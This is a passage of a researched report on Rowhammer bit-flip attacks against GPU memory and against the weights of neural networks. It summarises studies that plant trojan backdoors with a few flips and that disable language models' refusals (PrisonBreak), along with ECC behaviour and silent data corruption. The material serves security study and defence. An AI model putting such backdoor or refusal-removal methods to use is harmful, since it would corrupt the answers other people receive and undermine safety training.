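The flips-per-gigabyte figures are extrapolated from four banks, which hold only a quarter or half of a gigabyte. Even so, the improvement is very large, and the most vulnerable card comes close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that the strongest attacks have achieved on DDR4.

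Lin and colleagues describe the increase as 500 to 23,500 times, but this compares their most vulnerable card, the A5000, with earlier results from an A6000. On the same cards, the increase over GPUHammer is 143 to 2,602 times. GDDRHammer's main test produced 758 flips per gigabyte on one A6000, and GPUThor produced about 150 times as many per gigabyte on its A6000.

More flips also make the attack on page tables faster. With GPUHammer's method, the whole attack took almost 22 hours on the A6000, most of it spent searching for a usable flip. With GPUThor, it took about a minute on each of the four cards.

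### One, two and three flips under ECC

Earlier attacks rarely flipped two bits close enough together to defeat SECDED, which can repair only one flip in a block. If $n$ flips land at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

For the 57,247 flips on the A6000, with blocks of 16 bytes, this estimate gives 49 pairs, close to the 53 found. For the A5000, it gives 266, compared with 306 found. At GDDRHammer's 758 flips per gigabyte, all 48 GB of an A6000 would contain only about 0.2 pairs. Ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many pairs, which is why GPUThor threatens ECC when earlier attacks did not.

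For example, a small block might have 15 numbered bits, some of them check bits, and one extra bit that records whether the total number of ones is odd or even. If one bit flips, the checks give its number in binary. If two or more flip, the checks give a combination of their numbers, in which a binary digit is 1 if it is 1 in an odd number of them. Flips in bits 3 (0011) and 5 (0101) give 6 (0110).

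| Bits that flipped | Bit the checks point to | Number of flips, according to the extra bit | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Odd | Flips bit 5 back, so the data is correct |
| 3 and 5 | 6 | Even | Reports an error it cannot correct |
| 3, 5 and 9 | 15 | Odd | Flips bit 15, leaving four wrong bits |

Three flips can look exactly like one, so the hardware changes a healthy bit and reports no uncorrectable error.

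Lin and colleagues inferred the 16-byte block size, because NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code. They found that every uncorrectable error involved at least two flips within 32 bytes, but that the hardware sometimes corrected two flips at once within 32 bytes. They concluded that each 32 bytes contains two 16-byte blocks, each with one byte of check bits.

However, one byte is not quite enough for full SECDED. To locate a single flip among $k$ data bits and $r$ check bits, the code needs

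$$2^r \ge k + r + 1,$$

because the checks must give a different result for each possible position and one more for no error. With 128 data bits, $r$ has to be 8. Detecting every double flip requires one more check bit, making nine. Eight check bits in total can fully protect only 120 data bits. Either NVIDIA's code misses some double flips, or its layout differs from the one Lin and colleagues propose.

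The hardware's response to double flips also suggests that the code is not a textbook design. A textbook decoder would leave the data unchanged after detecting a double flip, but this hardware often changed other bits as well, leaving between 2 and 13 wrong.

### What happened with ECC on

The 387 double and two triple flips in the table came from cards with ECC off, so they show only what ECC might have failed to correct. Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from cloud providers that did not let them switch it on.

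With ECC on, bit-flip attacks caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of the A6000. The uncorrectable errors occurred about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. If recovery takes about 20 minutes, as it can in the cloud, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for roughly five and a half hours a day.

The GPU replaces a row after each uncorrectable error, but it has only eight spare rows per bank. In the experiment, one bank used all eight within 18 hours, and the GPU then marked itself as faulty.

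The researchers also gained root on the host with ECC on. They needed bits in the same block that would flip together, and they found these one at a time to avoid an error that would crash the GPU and retire the row. ECC corrects each single flip, but an ordinary program can still detect it because the GPU's report of the correction delays the end of the program by about 3 milliseconds. The search took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes to gain control of the GPU's memory.

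The silent corruption was more useful to the attacker because the GPU kept running normally. The researchers could then attack the driver as in *GPUBreach* and gain root with the IOMMU on. But this result depends on a single triple flip on one card. On a less vulnerable card, an attacker might search for a long time without finding a triple flip.

Detected errors were more common, and 26 of the 94 were in places suitable for the attack. After detecting an error, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, during which the program could still use the corrupted page table. That was too little time for the attack on the driver, but with the IOMMU off, the program could reach the host's memory directly and give itself root privileges in less than a millisecond. It kept them after the GPU crashed.

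ECC therefore makes the attack much slower but does not always stop it. With ECC off, finding a usable flip and taking over the GPU's memory took about a minute on the same card.

### Which GPUs are affected

All published flips come from cards with GDDR6 memory, and the cards in *GPUHammer*, *GDDRHammer*, *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* were all workstation models from the Ampere generation. Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on an A30 with HBM2, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, and several newer GPUs with GDDR6, including the L4 and L40, but found no flips. Two other Ampere GPUs, the A10 and a laptop RTX 3080, had none either, so being an Ampere model does not by itself make a GPU vulnerable. These tests covered only 1 GB of memory on each GPU and used methods developed for the cards that did have flips. Different versions of TRR may require different methods.

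An attacker can directly corrupt another customer's data only if both have data in the same memory bank, which is possible when they share a GPU through time slicing. *GPUHammer* points out that MIG gives each customer separate memory channels, and that confidential computing gives one customer the whole GPU. Both should prevent this kind of corruption. They may not prevent corruption of the attacker's own page tables, which *GPUBreach* lists as an open question for both.

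HBM is the most important case for large AI models, since most data-centre GPUs use it. Laboratory studies, including Olgun and colleagues' (2023) work on HBM2 chips, show that it is vulnerable to Rowhammer. Researchers in such studies use FPGA-based equipment to control the memory directly, without going through a GPU's caches and memory controller. *GPUHammer* cites a threshold of around 20,000 openings from this kind of testing, compared with 12,300 for the A6000.

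GPUHammer opened each row about 16,000 times between refreshes on the A6000. A similar rate on the A100 would have been below the HBM2 threshold, which could explain why no bits flipped there. GPUThor's 110,000 openings would be well above that threshold, so its failure on the A30 more likely came from a different version of TRR, a slower rate on that GPU, or error correction.

Some memory chips have their own error correction, known as on-die ECC. If one bit flips, the chip corrects it before sending the data to the GPU, so a program searching for flips reads back what it wrote. A search that finds nothing may therefore mean that no bits flipped, or that the chip corrected single-bit flips.

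According to Lin and colleagues, the A100's HBM2e, the H100's HBM3 and the RTX 5090's GDDR7 all have on-die ECC. On-die ECC makes an attack harder because the attacker can't easily see which single bits are weak, and so can't work out which ones might flip together. The underlying weakness remains, and several flips in one block can still cause a wrong correction, as they did on the A6000. HBM3 can signal that it has corrected an error, according to Hu and colleagues, so a GPU's maker may be able to detect flips that an attacker's program can't.

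## How can a few flipped bits ruin or backdoor a network?

Most single bit flips in a model's weights have no visible effect on its answers. A few destroy its accuracy, and others can add a hidden behaviour that the attacker controls. The effect depends on which bit flips, which weight it belongs to and how the computer stores that weight.

### The same weight in FP16 and INT8

FP16 stores a number's exponent in five bits, after adding 15 to it. A weight of 2<sup>−6</sup> (about 0.0156) therefore has the exponent bits 01001, or 9. If the first of these bits flips, they become 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 2<sup>10</sup> (1,024), which is 65,536 times its original value.

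If a neuron's sum is normally between −10 and 10 and the input to the damaged weight is 0.5, that one product is 512 and dominates the sum. The neuron's output then outweighs its neighbours' outputs in the next layer, and the error spreads from there. The flip does no harm if the weight's input is usually zero, or if ReLU removes the result. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which flipping this bit did serious damage for almost half of a network's weights.

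INT8 quantisation, which stores weights as small whole numbers, limits the damage from a flipped bit. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the scale factor is 0.5/127, and our weight of 0.0156 is stored as 4. Flipping the top bit turns 4 into −124, which represents about −0.49. The weight has changed by about 0.5, roughly 2,000 times less than in FP16, and is still no larger in magnitude than the layer's largest weight. Attackers usually need several such errors in different places to ruin a quantised model.

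### Searching for the most damaging bits

An attacker can't test every combination of bits in a model with millions of weights. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, narrowed the search with gradients, which developers also use to train networks. The gradient $\partial L/\partial w$ measures how quickly the loss $L$, the network's error, changes as a weight $w$ changes. If a flip changes the weight to $w'$, the loss should change by about

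$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}(w' - w).$$

In the INT8 example, the flip lowers the weight by about 0.5. If the gradient is −0.3, the loss should rise by about 0.15.

This estimate is reliable only for small changes, so the search also tests its best candidates. Each round has three steps:

1. Run a batch of images through the network and calculate the gradient for every bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, measure the actual loss, and flip the bit back.
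3. Find the layer where the loss rose most, and flip its bit for good.

The next round starts from the damaged network, so each flip adds to the effect of the earlier ones. A round needs only one test per layer, even if the network has a hundred million bits. The attacker doesn't need labelled images, because the search compares the damaged network's outputs with those of the original.

Rakin and colleagues attacked an INT8 version of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93.5 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 69.5% to 0.1%, no better than guessing. A hundred random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point, because half of the bits in an INT8 weight change its value by eight steps or fewer when flipped, and many weights hardly affect the output.

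The number of flips needed varied from run to run. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, five runs with different image batches took 6 to 22 flips. Using six or four bits per weight instead of eight gave no consistent protection. Flips early in a network can do more damage because later layers amplify the error. In a test on VGG16, 20 flips in the first layer lowered accuracy to about 10%, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%.

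The researchers made all these flips in software, and assumed that an attacker could flip any bit they chose.

### From simulation to real memory

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) dropped that assumption and described their work as the first hardware-based attack on quantised networks. The attack targeted DDR3 memory in an ordinary computer that ran the models on its CPU, without a GPU.

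The researchers first hammered their own memory to map its weak cells and found about 600,000. They then used a gradient search that skipped any bit the memory couldn't flip in the required direction. It also allowed only one flip per 4 KB page, the unit in which the operating system assigns memory.

Across 12 model-dataset combinations, between 2 and 24 flips reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, fell from 72.0% to 0.2% after two flips. ResNet-18 needed 24 flips, compared with 13 in Rakin and colleagues' simulation. The restrictions on which bits could flip may explain part of that difference, but removing them on the much smaller ResNet-20 reduced the number needed by only one.

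After the preparation, the 13 flips needed for VGG-16 took 66 seconds and lowered its accuracy from 93.2% to 10.8%. Accidental extra flips surprisingly made the attack less effective, so Yao and colleagues avoided them by controlling the data in the neighbouring rows, which affects whether a weak cell flips.

The damaged networks put nearly every image in the same category instead of answering at random, and the attacker could influence which one. When the search used only images from one category, 18 flips made ResNet-20 assign 99.6% of all test images to that category.

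### One flip on a GPU

The models in *GPUHammer* used FP16, so a single flip was enough. Lin and colleagues made the flips in hardware, on an RTX A6000 with ECC off. They tested five ImageNet classifiers with four of the eight weak cells they had found. For each model and cell, they made 50 attempts, moving the model a random distance in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. The table shows the lowest accuracy in those 50 attempts for two of the cells.

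| Model | Accuracy before | Flip in the top exponent bit | Flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The two cells are in the same position within a byte, but an FP16 weight takes up two bytes. One cell lined up with the byte that contains the exponent, and the other with the byte that contains only fraction bits. Moving the model in memory didn't change this, because its weights always start at an even address.

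The project's website summarises the result as a fall in accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is the figure for ResNet50, the most accurate of the five models. The average fell from 71.3% to 0.08%. These figures are the best of 50 attempts, but an attacker would need far fewer. Averaged over the models, the best of two attempts removed 20% of the original accuracy, and the best of eight removed more than 99%. Each attempt probably requires the victim to reload the model, so an attack could take a long time on a server that rarely restarts.

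The attack failed on FP32 models because none of the eight weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit. This was probably chance rather than protection from the FP32 format, because *GPUThor* later found many more weak cells on the same type of card.

### How a backdoor differs

An operator can easily notice that a model's accuracy has collapsed. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is harder to detect because the model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph. The model then gives the answer the attacker chose. In the attack by Hommes and colleagues, the attacker prepared a backdoor during training, but bit flips can also add one to a clean model that is already running.

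The first attack of this kind was Targeted Bit Trojan, followed by ProFlip. Both targeted quantised models. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Targeted Bit Trojan needed 84 flips on ResNet-20 and ProFlip needed 12. The paper classes both as purely algorithmic, meaning that the flips were simulated.

According to *Deep TROJ* (2024), attacks like these mostly change the last layer. This layer turns the features the network has detected into a score for each category, so the attacker can strengthen the link between a few features and the category they want. *Deep TROJ* instead flips bits in the page numbers that tell the computer where to find the model's weights, so that one block of weights replaces another.

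Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of flips to one with OneFlip, an attack on FP32 models described in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. Earlier attacks typically started with a trigger and searched for bits to match it, but a OneFlip attacker chooses the bit first and then designs a trigger for it.

For example, the last layer might multiply a feature by a weight of 0.75. Flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1.5. (Flipping the top one would give 2.5 × 10<sup>38</sup> and wreck the model.) The feature is usually weak, with a value of about 0.1, but the attacker designs a trigger that raises it to 10. This is how much the weight then adds to the score of the attacker's category:

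| Input | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Image with the trigger | 7.5 | 15 |

The flip barely affects ordinary images, but when the trigger is present, the extra 7.5 can be enough to make the network classify the image as the attacker's category. Across four image datasets, OneFlip succeeded on an average of 99.6% of images with the trigger and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 0.06%. Like Targeted Bit Trojan and ProFlip, it requires the model's weights and architecture and a small set of ordinary inputs, but no training data.

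These averages probably come from bits flipped in software. Li and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on a 16 GB Samsung DDR3 module, according to press coverage republished by CISO2CISO.

A single bit flip may also be enough to backdoor a quantised model, because a backdoor needs only a moderate change to a well-chosen weight, and an INT8 flip can provide that. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SOLEFLIP, which it describes as the first attack to backdoor a quantised model this way.

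### Backdoors on real memory modules

Hammering a row can flip every weak cell in it, including cells the attacker wanted to leave alone. Roy and colleagues tested how much this matters by running OneFlip on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers. On ResNet-20, it worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the module with the most, only 66.7% of images with the trigger produced the attacker's answer, and normal accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.2%. The results for a larger network, VGG-16, were worse:

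| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | OneFlip's success with the trigger | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

The network's accuracy was 93.3% before the attack, so an operator could well notice the damage. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip, because Yao and colleagues suppressed unwanted flips by controlling the neighbouring data, and a similar step might have helped here.

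Roy and colleagues' attack, ROBBIN, starts from a map of the module's weak cells. For each page of the model, it tries about 20 places in memory and calculates the combined effect of all the flips there. It keeps the place that most improves the backdoor without lowering accuracy too far. On all three modules, about 90% of images with the trigger produced the attacker's answer, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%. For an INT8 version of ResNet-20, ROBBIN needed 70 to 86 flips spread over 13 to 16 pages, far more than the single flip intended in OneFlip.

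The flips account for only part of that success rate. The trigger is a specially designed patch that covers about a tenth of the image, and it can also fool a network with no flipped bits. On ResNet-20, the patch alone produced the attacker's answer for 49% of images with FP32 weights and 62% with INT8. On the Micron module, the flips raised these figures to 90% and 95%, but they also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about five percentage points. An attacker who can put such a large patch in front of a camera may therefore gain less from a backdoor than the success rate suggests.

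### Knowing the weights

A gradient search requires a copy of the model, which attackers can realistically get for the many services that run publicly available models. Yao and colleagues suggest that attackers could obtain private weights through side channels, but the extraction in *BarraCUDA* was slow and partial, so stealing the weights would probably be much harder than flipping the bits.

Other attacks need less information. In Lin and colleagues' attack, the attacker places the model at random and doesn't need to know which weight the flip will hit. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues) plants trojans in "gray-box" models, which the attacker knows only in part. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) flips a bit in the code that runs the model instead of in its weights, so the attack doesn't depend on a particular model.

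### Finding a cell that flips the right way

The bit an attacker wants to flip has a fixed position among the 32,768 bits of its 4 KB page, so the attacker needs a page of physical memory with a weak cell in the same position. Yao and colleagues' 600,000 weak cells average about 18 per position. If half of them flip in each direction, about nine could make any particular flip.

With a thousandth as many weak cells, the chance of finding a suitable one would be less than 1 in 100, and the attacker would then have to flip less damaging bits. Yao and colleagues simulated this by keeping only 0.1% of the weak cells in their map. The attack still ruined AlexNet and VGG-11, but not VGG-16 or ResNet-20. ResNet-20 fills only 66 memory pages, which leaves the attacker few alternatives.

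Finding a usable memory page is much harder when an attack needs several flips in it, because the page must have weak cells in all the right positions. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) therefore limits its backdoor to one flip per page, after measuring how sparse weak cells are in DDR3 and DDR4 memory. When Roy and colleagues tested this attack on an INT8 version of VGG-16, 63% of images with the trigger produced the attacker's answer.

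The backdoor tests used ordinary computer memory, the DDR3 and DDR4 modules, but some GPUs now look similarly vulnerable. The memory Yao and colleagues used had about 150,000 weak cells per gigabyte, which is within the range *GPUThor* reports for workstation cards with ECC off. So an attacker might find enough suitable cells for a backdoor on such a card, although these studies did not test this.

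The direction of the flip matters too. The top exponent bit is 0 in any FP16 or FP32 weight smaller than 2, so only a flip from 0 to 1 can make the weight huge. Six of the eight flips in *GPUHammer* were from 0 to 1. In Yao and colleagues' attacks on quantised models, more than 70% of the useful flips were from 1 to 0.

Restarting a computer can reverse the direction in which a memory cell flips, because some memory controllers scramble data with a new random key at each restart. But the weak cells stay in the same places, so Yao and colleagues only had to retest the relevant ones. This took minutes, while mapping each bank from scratch took about five hours.

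### Getting the model into place

The attacker also has to get the model's data onto the chosen cells. Yao and colleagues' attacker releases the chosen memory so that the system reuses it at once, as in *GPUHammer*, but also loads the model's weights into it. This relies on Yao and colleagues' assumption that the attacker can open the same weight file as the victim, which is plausible for programs on one computer but much less so for two cloud customers in separate virtual machines.

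Roy and colleagues assume that the victim keeps using the same physical machine, since a map of weak cells is useless on any other. An attacker who rents cloud servers and gets a different one each time would have to map the cells again. If the model runs on a GPU, the attacker must also flip the bits in host memory before the server copies the weights to the GPU.

Reloading the weights from disk removes the flips, so an inspector who loads a fresh copy to look for a backdoor will find nothing wrong. Li and colleagues describe one exception, in which the flip happens at the end of training, before the developer saves the model, so every later copy contains the backdoor.

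## Can flipped bits change how a language model behaves?

A single flipped bit can sharply reduce a language model's accuracy, even though language models have far more weights than the image classifiers in the previous section. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 320 times as many weights as the classifier ResNet-50. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) cites an earlier attack that flipped 500 bits in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights. The model still judged 94% of film-review sentences correctly as positive or negative, but that attack only changed the signs of weights. In the same model, *SBFA* reports more than 70 bits that could each push accuracy below 50%, the level of guessing.

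Larger models tolerate more flips. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that after 5,000 flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 4.8%, while one with 70 billion still had 58.4%. This comparison favours the larger model, because 5,000 flips affect at most one in 14 million of its weights, compared with one in 300,000 in the smaller model. Having more weights reduces the effect of scattered errors but doesn't protect the few weights on which the whole model depends.

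### Collapse from a single bit

Guo and colleagues tested seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, in INT8 and in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits. As in FP16, flipping the first exponent bit can make a weight enormous, which may crash the program. The researchers therefore allowed only flips that kept a weight within its layer's normal range. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects.

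| Model | BF16, before and after one flip | INT8, before and after | Flips in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53%, 0% | 48%, 0% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71%, 0% | 63%, 0% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68%, 0% | 69%, 0% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72%, 0% | 64%, 4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77%, 0% | 79%, 8% | 1 |

The INT8 models also kept a few small groups of weights in BF16. When the attack could change those too, one flip was enough for every model.

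A score of 0% is worse than guessing, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) later wrote in *TFL* that attacks like this one typically produce nonsense that users can easily notice. A flip found using MMLU also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on school maths problems from 62% to 0%, and on school science questions from 83% to 41%.

The researchers made these flips in software and reported the best of three runs on 100 questions each, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general finding, which held for three model families.

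### Why one weight can matter so much

The error from a damaged weight depends on the activation it multiplies. If the weight changes by 0.64, the result changes by 0.64 when the activation is 1, but by 640 when it is 1,000. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) point out in *PrisonBreak* that very large activations are normal in language models. A damaged weight that multiplies one of them can do great harm even if the weight itself does not become unusually large.

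The error then spreads to other values. Llama 3.1 8B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers and repeatedly rescales the vector to a standard size. If the numbers have a typical size of 1 and the flip adds 640 to one of them, the vector's root-mean-square size rises from 1 to about 10, so rescaling shrinks all the other numbers to about a tenth of their proper size. Later layers receive this distorted vector, and any wrong token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one.

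The critical bits that Guo and colleagues found were clustered in a few places. In Llama 3.1 8B, many were in one matrix near the start of the model, where an error passes through nearly all the layers. When the researchers excluded that matrix, they still found 18 bits that could each ruin the model.

### Turning off refusals

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and this training is also stored in the weights. Yan and colleagues report that single flips in Qwen and DeepSeek models could cause factual errors, weaken reasoning or produce harmful answers. But after the flips meant to cause harmful answers, average accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. A model this inaccurate would be of little use to someone who wants working instructions.

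Yan and colleagues also claim to have flipped bits in real memory, using a program that made about 464 accesses per second. Even if the memory refreshed its rows only every 64 milliseconds, the program would make about 30 accesses between refreshes. Rowhammer on DDR4 takes around 10,000, so the flips they report probably had another cause.

*PrisonBreak* provides much stronger evidence. Coalson and colleagues flipped at most 25 bits in each of ten open models, which made the models answer harmful requests while largely preserving their other abilities. The models had 1.5 to 70 billion FP16 weights. An automatic classifier judged the answers to 159 harmful requests. The table compares the flips with GCG, a prompt-based attack that adds the same specially designed text to every request.

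| Model | Harmful answers before | With GCG | After bit flips | Flips | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | 12.0% | 72.3% | 94.3% | 5 | −1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 73.0% | 86.8% | 25 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 22.6% | 86.8% | 20 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.2% | 73.6% | 98.1% | 18 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 13.8% | 30.8% | 93.1% | 25 | −1.0 |
| Average of all ten | 9.1% | 51.9% | 89.6% | 18 | −2.3 |

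GCG is only one prompt-based attack, and others may work better. GCG also needs no access to the machine. Bit flips, however, affect everyone who uses the damaged model until the operator reloads it, and the attacker doesn't have to change anyone's prompts.

After the flips, the model still seems able to recognise a request it should refuse. Coalson and colleagues found that a pattern of activations that normally accompanies refusals was still largely present after the attack. They suggest that the flips strengthen the model's tendency to answer. This would help explain why so few flips are enough, since the model already has the knowledge it needs to answer and only the balance between answering and refusing has to shift.

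The results in the table come from simulated flips. Coalson and colleagues also carried out the attack with Rowhammer on an RTX A6000. They found ten weak cells in eight memory banks and needed only two of them. The GPU-sharing software moved the idle model to host memory and back, so the attacker could place a different weight on the same weak cell each time. With 19 to 25 flips, five models with 7 to 13 billion weights gave harmful answers to 69–91% of the requests. General accuracy fell by 3.3 points on average.

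This is good evidence that the attack works on real hardware, but it depended on a favourable set-up. The attacker and the victim shared the GPU through time slicing, ECC was off, and the attacker relied on a particular memory manager and on the swapping to host memory. In a simulated test on Vicuna-7B, the attack was also less effective with INT8 weights, producing harmful answers to 36.5% of requests, compared with about 90% in floating-point formats.

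### Wrong, long and chosen answers

Other attacks try to cause less obvious harm than a collapse. *SilentStriker* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) made models give wrong answers in fluent language, and *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) made them write far too much. *TFL* made them give specific wrong answers to selected questions.

| Attack | Aim | Models | Bits flipped | Type of flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
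| *SilentStriker* | Fluent but wrong answers | Five, open weights, 3 to 32 billion | 50 in INT8, 100 in FP4 | Simulated |
| *BitHydra* | Longer and costlier answers | Ten, open weights, 1.5 to 16 billion | 1 to 4 | Simulated |
| *TFL* | Chosen wrong answers | Three, open weights, 8 to 14 billion | 3 to 14 | Rowhammer set up on DDR3 host memory, but not clearly used for the reported scores |

In *SilentStriker*, flipping 50 bits in an INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on school maths problems from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the model's text at 66.0 out of 100 before the attack and 61.1 after. An operator who only checked whether the output was readable could easily miss the damage.

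*BitHydra* flips bits to lower the score of the token that ends an answer. Suppose the model has finished its answer and gives this token a probability of 90%. If a flip lowers the token's score by 10, the odds of stopping fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the probability drops to about 0.04%. The other tokens keep the same odds relative to each other, so the text can stay coherent as it continues. In Llama 3 8B, answers averaged 260 tokens before the attack, and one flip made all 100 test answers reach the limit of 2,048. Across the ten models, at least 90% of answers reached the limit.

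Prompts can also make answers longer, but the attacker pays for those extra tokens, whereas with flipped bits the operator and its other customers bear the cost. The bit-flip attack would be fairly easy to notice, though, because nearly every answer would end at the length limit.

*TFL* changed the answers to two questions, about the first president of the United States and the world's highest mountain. Plausible mistakes needed fewer flips. It took one flip to make Qwen3-8B answer that the first president was William Henry Harrison, who was the ninth, and eight to make it answer "Sakiko".

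The attack probably harmed factual knowledge substantially, although Guo and colleagues describe its effect on other questions as minor. After the attack, an INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 36% on a general-knowledge quiz, while Xu and colleagues measured 74.8% on the same quiz for an undamaged version. Any differences in how the two papers ran the test are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

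An AI agent also chooses its actions by generating tokens, so flips could in principle make it call the wrong tool or send a message to the wrong person, though none of these experiments tested this. Causing such an error would probably be harder than changing the answer to one fixed question, because an agent's choice depends on a long and changing context.

### Closed models on many GPUs

These attacks generally start from a copy of the weights, which companies that sell access to closed models do not publish. An attacker could look for critical bits in a similar open model and flip the bits in the same positions in the closed one. Coalson and colleagues tested this approach on pairs of open models:

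| Model used to find the bits | Model attacked | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, earlier training stage | Tulu 3 8B | 8.2% | 70.4% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 49.1% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.3 | Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | 13.8% | 16.4% |

The attack worked only when both models came from the same pre-trained model, which means their weights were probably still similar. A company that adapts a public model is therefore exposed even if it keeps its own version secret. A model trained from scratch is much safer unless the attacker obtains its weights.

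Size alone probably offers little protection. The largest model in these studies, Llama 3 70B, gave harmful answers more often after the attack than any other model. Much larger models probably have critical bits too, since they also rescale their activations and feed each token back in, but these experiments didn't test any model with more than 70 billion weights.

Splitting a large model across GPUs can also make an attack harder. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. If an attack needed 18 bits scattered at random, the attacker would have to flip bits on about ten of those GPUs. An attacker could avoid this by choosing bits that are stored together. *BitHydra* changes only the weights for the token that ends an answer, and the main version of *TFL* changes only the last layer. An attack that ruins the model with a single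 flip would also need only one GPU, because that GPU would pass its corrupted results to the others.

A large service also runs many copies of its model, and flips in one copy affect only the requests that reach that copy. Its GPUs typically use HBM, and no published attack has flipped bits in HBM from an ordinary GPU program. An attacker would have to find a way to do this before any of these methods could work on such a service.

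### Easier ways to change a model

An attacker who can flip 20 chosen bits in a model may be able to do much more with one flip elsewhere. Lin and colleagues corrupted a page table on the same type of card that Coalson and colleagues used, and gained access to all of the GPU's memory. An attacker with that access can rewrite as many weights as they like. For comparison, Coalson and colleagues tested a method that removes refusals by editing billions of weights. It led to harmful answers to 79.8% of requests and lowered general accuracy by only 0.2 points, less than the bit flips did.

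A malicious host operator has even less need for Rowhammer unless confidential computing protects the model, because they can replace the weight file, change the model's hidden instructions or edit its answers before they reach the user. A changed file also survives a restart, unlike bit flips in memory.

People who only want harmful answers can use an open model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, as Coalson and colleagues did to generate example answers for their attack. Flipping bits in a model's weights is more useful to someone who shares the machine and wants to change the answers other people receive, but can't take control of the machine or alter the model's files.

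## Can corrupted weights be detected or tolerated?

Operators of large GPU clusters already deal with errors that no attacker caused. In silent data corruption, a defective chip gets a calculation wrong, such as a multiplication, and stores the wrong result without reporting an error. ECC does not catch this because it only checks that memory returns what the chip wrote. Operators have several ways of finding defective chips, but these don't necessarily stop an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

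### Faults nobody intends

In 2021, Google and Meta each described processors in their data centres that silently miscalculated. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. Finding the faulty devices is slow. Meta (2022) reported that brief tests run alongside normal work found 70% of the faults within 15 days, while longer tests during maintenance could take six months to find as many. Only the longer tests found the other 30%.

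Training a language model exposes these faults because it runs thousands of chips for months. Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs stopped 466 times in 54 days, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected, according to Synopsys' *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout*. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred once every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

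*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, which are 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of monitored training at ByteDance. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which fits Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so counts of interrupted jobs, like Meta's, probably miss most silent corruption.

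Testing GPUs before use cannot catch the many that become faulty with age. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared about a year after it. When repeating the same work, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others about once in 100 million attempts. Many failed only with certain operations or ranges of numbers, so standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

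### What a faulty chip does to a model

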